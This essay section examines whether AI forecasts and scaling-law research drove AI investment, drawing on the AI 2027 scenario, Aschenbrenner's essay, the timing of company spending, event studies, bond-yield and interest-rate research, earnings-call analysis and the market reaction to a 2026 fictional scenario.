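The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it and was worried. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

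So Vance had understood the scenario's dilemma as well as its date, and his doubt about pausing was much like the one that drives the characters in the "race" ending. He probably didn't get that view from the scenario, because he had argued in Paris that February, two months before it came out, that worrying about safety wouldn't win the AI race. His remarks in May suggest that the warning made him uneasy but didn't change his position.

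Investors can act on the timeline in "AI 2027" more easily than on its warning. An investor who expects AGI soon can buy shares in chipmakers on their own, but refusing to buy them would do almost nothing to stop a race. Acting on the warning requires governments and companies to cooperate with competitors they don't trust. A reader can therefore accept every part of "AI 2027" and still act only on its timeline. As the timeline spreads, people also leave out that some of its authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than before.

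"Situational Awareness" can be read selectively in the same way. Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to the problem of controlling superintelligence and wrote that failure "could easily be catastrophic", but investors could act on the rest of the essay through his fund.

### Whether the essays create the race

The main criticism of such essays is that predicting a race can start one. Suppose two governments would each begin a crash programme if they thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so. At first, each puts the chance at 30%, and neither begins. A persuasive essay then raises both estimates to 60%, so both begin. The essay appears to have been right, although the race happened only because people believed it.

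Aschenbrenner's account of China is open to this criticism. He wrote that China could still compete, and thought it likely that Beijing would have started a formidable AGI effort by about 2027. He therefore justified the American project partly by a Chinese effort he expected to come later. His essay was also public, so Chinese officials could read an American's argument that AGI would decide the military balance. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener making a related point about the atomic bomb, that the most important secret was that it could be built.

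Aschenbrenner replies that people who see a crisis coming must speak up, because governments otherwise act late and badly. He recalls that in February 2020 it seemed obvious to him that Covid would overwhelm the country, but almost nobody took it seriously, and all he could do was "buy masks and short the market". Within weeks the country shut down and Congress was spending trillions. He also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who believed that slow officials had delayed the atomic bomb project by at least a year. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the project, at first received only $6,000.

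The Covid analogy is weaker than it looks, because a virus spreads whether or not anyone predicts it, while an arms race depends on what governments believe about each other. The atomic bomb is a closer analogy, but it also supports the critics, since many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project did so because they feared a German bomb, and the German programme turned out to be far behind.

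The reply defends some parts of the essay better than others. Protecting laboratories from spies and preparing officials for powerful AI would be useful whether or not China is racing. But building AGI as fast as possible makes sense only if a rival is close and the winner can control what it builds.

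## Companies that had the same findings, and when they spent

Baidu published evidence that AI improves predictably with scale in December 2017, two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. But Baidu didn't announce a language model as large as GPT-3 until December 2021. This gap suggests that a published finding isn't enough to make a company spend.

Other companies could read the same papers, so when they spent is a rough test of what led them to invest. If it was the findings, companies that knew of them should have scaled up soon after the papers came out, whereas if it was products, spending should have jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

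### Baidu's measurements

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of their training sets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each portion, the researchers looked for the model size that gave the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The project used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

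In all four areas, error followed a power law in the amount of training data. The slope depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Exponent | Error remaining after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.31 | 49% |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 | 50% |
| Translation | −0.13 | 74% |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.09 | 81% |
| Language modelling, by word | −0.07 | 86% |

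The tasks use different measures of error, so the comparison is only approximate, but language looked like the worst place to spend money on data. A company using the table to decide where to invest would probably have chosen images or speech. OpenAI later found a similarly shallow slope for language and still scaled up its language models.

The paper gives commercial reasons for the research and doesn't mention safety. Its introduction argues that better accuracy improves products, which attracts users and then more investment. It calls larger datasets and more computing a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new model designs, and says that predicting error would help estimate the cost of an advance. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made much the same argument more than four years later.

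Some investors could have seen the result. A website about exchange-traded funds republished an article by Baidu Research, which hoped the findings would help "speed up deep learning progress". A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), said the work could affect company strategies and thanked Nathan Benaich, a technology investor, for highlighting it. That September, Hestness (2018) gave a talk called *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)* at an industry conference in San Francisco.

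Baidu's researchers also used the power laws to calculate how much scaling it would take to reach the accuracy targets that experts wanted. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) found that datasets would have to grow by 33 to 971 times and models by 6.6 to 456 times, in some cases to hundreds of billions of parameters. Training would take decades or even centuries on the systems of the day.

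In 2019 Baidu researchers roughly predicted the size of GPT-3, but they treated such large models as a problem for chip designers. Part of the difficulty was that their language models were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, so the work was hard to divide among many chips. OpenAI used the transformer, which processes all the words of a training passage at once.

Baidu's inaction shows that knowing about a power law wasn't enough to make a company build a giant model. But Baidu had a weaker case for spending than OpenAI did in 2020, because it had no equation for the best use of a compute budget and its language models were poorly designed for large-scale training.

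### The 2019 formula and the question of who would have found it next

A mostly academic team came closer to OpenAI's result four months before OpenAI published it. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted to predict the error of a large model from small ones. Baidu's team had needed to search among large models to find its curves, which was expensive. The simplified version of the new formula was:

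error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c

Here n is the amount of training data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that more data and parameters can't remove. The other letters are constants fitted to each task. The team tested a slightly more complicated version on six collections of images and three of text. In one test on images and one on text, it fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors of the larger ones. The predictions were typically within about 5% of the actual errors.

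The formula has the same three terms as the equation DeepMind fitted in its 2022 Chinchilla work, but Rosenfeld and colleagues had tested it on much smaller models. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters and was trained on 100 million words. They gave practical reasons for the work, mainly the high cost of training large models by trial and error.

Judging by these papers, somebody would probably have published a scaling law for language models within a year or two even without OpenAI's safety researchers. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, write that two groups found such laws independently, one for recurrent networks and the other, at OpenAI, for transformers. The two groups' work may not have been entirely independent, because Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before he joined OpenAI, and Hestness and colleagues used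 speech data from a paper he had led there. But this overlap suggests that the idea came from commercial research before a safety team worked on it.

### DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving led research in OpenAI's safety group before moving to DeepMind in October 2019. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language" hypothesis, the idea that training on language alone could lead to general intelligence. This is an unusually direct case of a safety researcher bringing the argument for scale to a competitor.

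Irving's reasons were similar to Amodei's. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he said that he, Amodei and Paul Christiano wanted to test safety methods in which people and machines talk through a problem. The methods needed models that could use language, so he continued this work at DeepMind by "scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms". When the interviewer asked whether his work on overseeing AI was close to capabilities research, Irving agreed that it carried a risk of accelerating AGI. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the right time to slow AI down had already come.

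The memo doesn't seem to have changed spending much by itself. Hao writes that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models, about half a year or more after Irving circulated his argument. The memo may still have helped DeepMind react quickly, because the company already had someone on staff who knew how OpenAI thought about scale.

DeepMind reacted quickly to GPT-3. It had assembled its training text by November 2020. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post, says that DeepMind's Gopher model matched or beat GPT-3 that December, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Training Gopher took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, 1.6 times the compute used for GPT-3. DeepMind kept the model private for a year, so the announcement date makes its response look much slower than it was.

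Rae and colleagues describe GPT-3 as achieving in practice the gains that scaling research had predicted, which suggests that the scaling equations added something to what the model itself demonstrated. But DeepMind didn't reorganise itself around language. Its announcement of Gopher, *Language modelling at scale*, presents the work as "part of a broader portfolio of AI research". Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, later said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis* that the success of scaling had surprised almost everyone, including those who first worked on the idea.

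### Google

Google knew that scale helps without needing a safety team's research. It had invented the transformer and designed its own AI chips. Hestness and colleagues noted that by 2019 its researchers had said they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, had been saying for years that bigger models and more data give better results, according to Latent Space, which interviewed him in February 2026.

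Hao reports that GPT-3 shocked Google's researchers, because OpenAI had beaten them with their own invention. Dean urged his division to pool the computing it was using for separate language and multimodal (text plus images or sound) projects and train one giant model. By her account, Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them, and Dean grumbled that the company had missed a major opportunity. Dean told Latent Space that he had written in a one-page memo that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources".

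Google published PaLM, a very large language model, in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) gives its size as 540 billion parameters. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. Google was willing to pay for scale in 2022, but it hadn't made one such model a priority for the whole company.

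That changed within five months of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" over the threat to its business. The following April the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). In a later memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, Pichai wrote that Google had also unified the teams that run its AI infrastructure, partly to allow "smarter compute allocation", which was close to what Dean had asked for.

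A threat to Google's search revenue can explain the timing more easily than OpenAI's scaling law, which Google had known about for almost three years. A company that earns its money from search has little reason to rush out a product that might replace search until a rival offers one. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports a similar explanation from a DeepMind employee who worked on training models. The employee said Google neglected AI coding agents because it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT.

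### Meta and the Chinese companies

After GPT-3 appeared, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) asked their managers for the resources to build something similar. Hao writes that the managers weren't interested, so the researchers gathered what computing power they could. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, didn't believe that pure scaling would produce real scientific progress and expected it to reach its limits soon. In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, Meta published OPT-175B, which had the same number of parameters.

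LeCun knew about the scaling results but drew a different conclusion from them. The results didn't change what Meta's leaders believed, so Meta didn't get past the third step from research to spending. ChatGPT changed their minds. Hao says it made Mark Zuckerberg deeply regret having stayed out of the race, and he then put the company's full resources into it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, took more than a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3.

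Chinese companies built large models sooner than Meta did. Huawei announced one with 200 billion parameters in April 2021. Inspur, which makes servers, followed in October with 245 billion, and Baidu in December with 260 billion. According to Hao, the large Chinese companies built these models without suspending their other research projects.

A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, could have done what OpenAI did, because it would never have got $1 billion without a clear account of what the technology would look like and what it would be good for. Chinese companies and investors had doubted that there would be customers, and a scaling law does little to remove that doubt. After ChatGPT, they could see how they might earn their money back, and they began to pay for giant models enthusiastically.

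### Research budgets moved before company budgets

Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put "unqualified sums" into scaling until after ChatGPT. In early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that many institutions were already building large models, partly in response to scaling laws. Their timeline of about ten such models includes one from AI21 Labs, a small Israeli company.

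| Company | Early contact with the finding | Large model before ChatGPT | Months after the GPT-3 paper | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Irving's memo, late 2019 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 | Merged with Google Brain, April 2023 |
| Huawei | GPT-3, 2020 | PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 | Wider Chinese funding for giant models, from early 2023 |
| Baidu | Its own paper, December 2017 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021 | 19 | Chatbot released, March 2023 |
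| Google | OpenAI's scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 23 | "Code red", December 2022 |
| Meta | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 | Company-wide effort, from 2023 |

All five companies had built a model at least as large as GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out, and all changed their plans again afterwards. So Ganguli's team and Hao can both be right, because they describe different budgets.

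GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million to train, by Lyzhov's estimate. By a rough calculation, PaLM would have cost about $40 million to $100 million at the same price per operation. In 2018, Ryan Carey estimated that a company like Google spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, so PaLM would have taken at most 0.5% of that. The head of a research division can find that much money, especially if the company already owns the chips, but building data centres for tens of billions of dollars requires the chief executive and the board to agree.

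The order of events also suggests what persuaded each group. Baidu had its power law for more than two years without building a giant model, and DeepMind had Irving's memo for months. Research divisions acted after seeing GPT-3 work, and whole companies acted after seeing the public use ChatGPT. Published equations may have made researchers more confident that the next model would also be better, but no company in the table clearly scaled up because of the equations alone.

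Both accounts have weaknesses as evidence. Hao interviewed many people after ChatGPT had made large models look like an obvious investment, and people who had been refused computing had good reason to remember the refusal as a missed opportunity. Her claim also depends on the word "unqualified", since $100 million is a lot of money by most standards. Ganguli's team had a stake in large models and inferred motives from a list of announcements.

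### What the comparison leaves open

Five companies make a small sample, and they weren't independent. Google's parent company owned DeepMind, DeepMind had hired Irving from OpenAI, and Amodei had worked at both Baidu and Google. Companies also keep some work secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so there may have been other early responses that outsiders don't know about.

The timing of the later spending is hard to interpret too. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so companies learned at almost the same time that chatbots were popular and that the underlying models were still improving. Some of the chips that arrived in 2023 must have been ordered before either release.

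The largest difficulty is that ChatGPT came from OpenAI's scaling work. If scaling laws influenced the other companies only indirectly, through ChatGPT, Google and Meta would still have spent when they did.

That indirect effect depends on how soon another company would have produced something like GPT-3 and offered it to the public. Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic's founders, guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The growth of Google's models suggests a shorter delay for the model itself. Google's BERT had 345 million parameters in October 2018, and its T5 had 11 billion a year later, about 32 times as many. Neither came out of a safety project, and Google published both before OpenAI published its scaling laws. At that pace, the further 16-fold increase needed to match GPT-3 would have taken about ten months. Two models are very weak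 evidence of a trend, and each step was much more expensive than the last, so the real delay could easily have been two or three times as long.

Google knew the scaling laws and announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, but still hadn't opened it to the general public as a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared eighteen months later. Ellen's guess of a few years' delay is more plausible for the launch of a popular chatbot than for the technology behind it. How long the launch was delayed would have depended mostly on when some company was willing to release a chatbot.

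## Statistical tests of whether forecasts moved investment

Five companies are too few for a statistical test, but financial markets produce thousands of prices every day. If a forecast changed what investors thought AI was worth, some of those prices should have moved when investors learned of it. Economists have tested for such movements after releases of AI models and news about AI risk. No published study seems to have done so for research on scaling laws, compute trends or timelines, so the closest studies provide only indirect evidence.

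### How an event study works

An event study estimates how a share would have moved without a piece of news and compares that with what it did. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, call the difference the abnormal return. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the day on which investors learned the news.
2. Use the share's daily returns over the previous year or so to measure how it usually moves with the market.
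3. Predict the share's return on the chosen day from what the market did.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual return.
5. Compare the result with the abnormal returns on ordinary days.

Suppose a chipmaker's share price usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2.5%. An important paper comes out on a day when the market rises 1% and the share rises 5%. The predicted return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is the remaining 3.5%. Abnormal returns at least that large, up or down, occur on about one ordinary day in six, so this one is not good evidence that the paper raised the share price.

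By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. For a single event, that requires a move of about 4.9% (1.96 × 2.5%). Averaging over similar events reduces the noise, so the threshold falls with the square root of their number, to about 1.2% for sixteen events. A true effect exactly at the threshold would pass the test only half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true effect would have to be about 7% for one event or 1.8% for sixteen.

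Most publications would move Nvidia's share price by much less than the test could detect. When Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws on 23 January 2020, Nvidia was worth roughly $150 billion, so a 4.9% move meant more than $7 billion. Training GPT-3 cost at most $12 million by Lyzhov's estimate. The paper could have led a hundred companies to train a model of that size, for at most $1.2 billion in all, without producing a detectable jump in Nvidia's shares. Only investors who foresaw how much larger later models would be had reason to react more strongly. China also locked down Wuhan that day, which would make any move in the shares harder to attribute to the paper.

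### Model releases and bond yields

The closest test uses government bonds instead of shares. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around the release of major AI models. A yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, so it falls when the price rises. A government bond's payments are fixed, so its price depends mainly on how much people value money in the future, while share prices also depend on expected profits. If investors expect AI to change living standards or threaten human survival, that should affect what they will pay today for money that arrives in twenty years.

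The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Long-term bond yields fell around these dates, some by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines often began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models.

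To judge whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeated the analysis on each set. They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

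| Releases | Within 15 trading days | Within 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 |

This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that something about the faster-than-expected releases mattered to bond investors. A second method, which shifts the bond data in time instead of choosing random dates, gives weaker results. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three releases also removes the statistical significance, though the direction stays the same. An earlier version used only 15 dates, according to MIT Sloan, so the pattern held when the sample doubled.

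Andrews and Farboodi use the Metaculus forecasts to sort model releases into good and bad news about AI progress. This comes close to testing whether timeline forecasts affected bond investors, but it doesn't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the releases. Forecasters and investors could both have been reacting to the same new model without reading each other. Isolating a forecast's effect would require days on which a forecast changed and no model came out.

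In the same study, the S&P 500 index of large American companies and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently around these model releases than around random dates. If the launch of a major model doesn't reliably move Nvidia's share price, an article about training compute is unlikely to have a detectable effect on it.

### Interest rates and short timelines

A different approach ignores individual events and looks at the level of interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either expectation should make savings scarcer and push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In the simplest version:

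real interest rate = impatience + (expected growth × a)

Impatience is the return people want just for waiting, and *a* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and *a* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as their benchmark for AI as important as the industrial revolution.

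Actual rates have been far below that. In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that, because long-term rates were low, either such AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range.

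Interest-rate data can rule out a widespread belief in extremely fast growth, but they can't detect a modest change in expectations. Using surveys and bond data from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates. If investors came to expect growth of 5% instead of 2%, rates might therefore rise by about 1.6 points. By Halperin's estimate, long-term rates have risen about twice that much since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and inflation.

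Economists disagree even about whether good news about AI should raise or lower bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that such news coincided with falling yields, while the simple theory predicts rising ones. In their basic model, the average AI release would imply a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth, or a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth would total almost 1.5 points, which they recognise as surprisingly large.

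In other economic models, good news about AI can lower yields. In a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. AI enriches people who own risky assets, while people who mainly hold safe bonds may have less future income and so want to save more. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calls the falling yields a puzzle for the standard theory, and its writers have proposed that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the price of insurance against a US default. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone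 can download.

A fall in yields therefore doesn't show whether investors became more willing to pay for AI. The level of rates is more informative. It suggests that bond investors as a group gave little weight to AGI transforming the economy within a decade or two, even as companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. A few technology companies and their backers could finance a boom without persuading everyone else.

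Bond traders may not even have assigned a probability to transformative AI, as a commenter on the forum post *AGI and the EMH* argues. The commenter suggests that a search of trading firms' internal communications would find almost nothing about AI timelines and interest rates. If so, a low rate shows only that timeline forecasts haven't reached the traders who set it.

### What companies say when they invest

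Earnings calls, in which managers discuss quarterly results with investors, are closer to the spending decisions. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) searched the call transcripts of American public companies for sentences about AI and counted the positive and negative words in them. They called a company AI-positive if its score was well above the long-run average. The share of AI-positive companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% in the third quarter of 2025.

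In the first three quarters of 2025, capital spending grew about 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at the rest. AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in investment by public companies since early 2024. Nearly all of that growth came from the largest companies, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

Optimism and spending were correlated, but this doesn't establish which came first. Managers who have just committed billions to data centres have good reason to sound positive about AI on the next call. On the calls, they attributed the spending to customer demand. Alphabet cited strong demand for AI infrastructure, and Amazon said it was investing to support demand for AI and its other services. This favours the rival claim that sales drove investment, as far as managers' explanations to shareholders are reliable.

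Kalyani and Li's list of search phrases includes "deep learning", "neural network" and "ChatGPT", but not "scaling laws", "compute" or "AGI". The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* analysed more than 900,000 sentences about productivity from earnings calls and didn't look for scaling laws either. Searching earnings calls for scaling laws would be easy, and would show when managers began to use the idea in public and whether that was before or after they raised their budgets. It would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which held no public earnings calls in the years that matter most.

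*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) applied a similar test to news coverage. It sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk into topics and tested whether shares that were more sensitive to a topic earned different returns. They did for some topics but not others. Companies expanded their assets faster if their shares tended to do well when one group of stories, largely about AI policy and regulation, was prominent. This links AI news to company growth, but stories about regulation are a poor proxy for forecasts of what more compute will achieve.

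### Two shocks to the belief in scaling

Twice, many investors suddenly had reason to doubt that spending more on compute would be profitable. If belief in scaling was sustaining investment, spending plans should have weakened afterwards.

The first came in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading laboratories were getting smaller improvements from larger models than they had expected. This was the most direct public challenge to scaling since 2020. Nvidia's shares fell by less than 2% on the first trading day after the earliest report, far below the 4.9% threshold. The reports came days after an American presidential election, so prices were moving for other reasons.

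Spending plans rose in January. Early that month Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and Meta set a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025.

The second shock was much larger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model used computing worth less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors seem to have feared that developers would need far fewer chips.

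Nvidia's 17% fall on 27 January was clearly unusual even without a formal test, but it shows how an event study can go wrong. By then DeepSeek's cost figure was a month old and its R1 model a week old. Nvidia's shares had risen on the first two trading days after R1 came out, so a researcher who used the release date would have concluded that DeepSeek had no effect or a positive one. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was also at the top of Apple's download chart, so investors were reacting to a popular product as well as to a finding about compute.

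Controlling for the wider market is also a problem, because subtracting the market's movement would remove part of the effect under study. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% that day. Nvidia made up between 6% and 7% of the index, so its fall accounted for about 1.1 percentage points of that drop. An index of chipmakers would be an even worse control, because the DeepSeek news hit nearly all of them. Johannesson and colleagues warn about this problem in lawsuits, where news from one AI company can move the industry index that experts use as a control.

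Spending rose even though prices had fallen. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced a 2025 capital budget of about $75 billion and Amazon one of about $100 billion, both large increases. Both companies then spent faster than planned. According to figures that Kalyani and Li quote, Alphabet spent $24 billion in the third quarter, 28% more than a quarter of its original budget. Amazon had spent $89.9 billion by the end of September, a rate of about $120 billion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion for 2025, with a forecast of roughly double that amount for 2026.

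The simplest explanation is that these companies' budgets didn't depend on public beliefs about scaling, which would count against research as the main driver of investment, at least by 2025. But their managers may never have shared the doubts. Two months before the reports of diminishing returns, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which suggested that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning offered new ways to turn compute into better results. DeepSeek's efficiency could also increase demand for chips, since people use more of something when it gets cheaper. And companies that have already ordered chips and leased land can't cut their budgets within weeks.

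Neither episode says much about 2020, when OpenAI had no sales to sustain its budget if confidence in scaling fell.

Wachter and Wachter also warn that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with the spending. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter use a model to infer from this spending that economic growth is likely to be high, although very uncertain. Halperin infers from interest rates that investors expect nothing so dramatic. The two inferences are compatible if technology companies and bond investors hold different beliefs, which they may. Some of the companies may also be spending mainly because they fear losing their existing business.

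### A scenario that may have moved prices

The best candidate for a publication that moved prices on a known day is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", released on Sunday 22 February 2026 by Citrini Research, the publisher of a popular financial newsletter. It is fiction and has nothing to do with scaling laws. In the story, set two years later, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that, for the first time, a piece of fiction may have helped push the market down the following week.

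The S&P 500 fell 1% on the Monday. Citrini had named DoorDash and American Express as losers. The Edge Singapore reports that each fell more than 6.5%, and that a fund of software shares fell 4.8%. If the delivery company's shares were as sensitive to the market as the chipmaker's in the earlier example, the market's fall would account for 1.5 percentage points of DoorDash's drop and leave an abnormal return of about −5%, just past the threshold for a single event.

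But there was a lot of other news that day. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) mentions President Trump's new tariffs before it mentions AI. IBM fell 13%, the most of any well-known technology company, but heise online's *Nervous stock markets* points out that IBM wasn't in Citrini's scenario. Anthropic had just said that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. PBS's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* reports that United Airlines lost 5.2% after a snowstorm, so a fall of that size can have an ordinary cause.

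Investors had also been selling such shares for weeks. The S&P 500 had dropped 1.6% on 12 February, more than on the Monday after Citrini's essay. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) attributed the 12 February drop to fears about companies that AI might harm. Earlier that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers about their jobs and drawn 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Citrini probably chose companies that already looked vulnerable, so their shares might have fallen further than others even without its essay.

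A better test would pair each company named in the essay with a close competitor that the essay didn't mention, and compare their returns on the Monday. A gap between the two groups would be hard to attribute to tariffs or general fear of AI. How long the gap lasted would also matter. The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on the Tuesday, and *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a rebuttal that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published within days.

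The essay probably had some effect, since shares in several of the companies it named fell sharply on the first trading day after it appeared. A vivid story can therefore influence investors within a day, and no scaling paper is known to have done so. But the essay led investors to sell shares in companies that AI might damage. Selling DoorDash shares gives an AI developer no money to train a model, so even a clear result would show an effect on share prices without showing whether the essay affected AI investment.

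### Why simple tests fail for the early decisions

The decisions that matter most here had almost no visible effect on public markets. OpenAI was private when it paid for GPT-3, and so was Anthropic when it first raised money. Private companies get a new valuation only every year or so, when they sell shares, and by then many other things have changed. Microsoft was public, but its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was only about 0.1% of its market value. Even if shareholders had expected the deal to return ten times its cost, Microsoft's shares would have risen by only about 1%.

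Ideas about scaling also spread slowly. Researchers discussed results with colleagues before publishing them, a few investors heard from friends, and others found out years later from a podcast. An event study can cover a longer period by adding up abnormal returns, but the noise grows with the square root of the number of days. With a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, the threshold for a six-month period of 126 trading days is about 55%, so a paper could raise a share's value by half without passing the test.

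Product releases often coincided with forecasts. OpenAI published GPT-3 four months after the scaling laws paper, so any window long enough to capture investors who learned from the paper slowly also includes GPT-3. A larger sample doesn't help if forecasts and products regularly appear together, because averaging removes random noise but not the effect of the products. Unrelated news can also obscure a forecast's effect. "AI 2027" came out on 3 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell almost 5% after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world the day before.

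### A better test

Documents written at the time of each decision would be much more useful than prices. Venture capital firms, cloud companies and AI laboratories usually write a memo before they commit a large sum. A researcher could collect memos from 2018 to 2023, including those for deals the firms turned down, and record the date, the amount, the expected return and every reason given. The people recording this information should not know the outcomes, because knowing that an investment succeeded could make the reasoning behind it look better.

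Projects that a firm considered twice would be the most informative. If managers rejected a large model in 2019, then read the scaling laws and approved it in 2020 because their estimate of success had risen, that would be direct evidence for the strong claim. If they approved it both times but doubled the budget the second time, that would support the weak claim. Memos that discuss only customers, competitors and cloud revenue would favour the rival explanation. Microsoft's emails about OpenAI, which became public through a lawsuit, show that such documents can be very informative, though redactions can hide a lot.

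Interviews could fill some gaps, because people don't write down everything that persuades them. The interviewer should first ask for an unprompted account of the decision, then show the memo and ask about any differences between the two. The interviewer could also ask what each person would have done if the scaling paper had appeared two years later. The answers would be guesses, but finance directors and people who opposed the spending may guess differently from the researchers who now take credit for it.

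Epoch AI has sold work to two investment firms. To test whether current research affects investment, a researcher could compare the change in those firms' AI holdings after they bought the work with the change at similar firms that bought none. With invented numbers, if the buyers raised the share of AI in their portfolios from 10% to 18% while the others went from 10% to 15%, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 3 percentage points. But two buyers are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a fund that pays for research on AI was probably already planning to invest more in AI.

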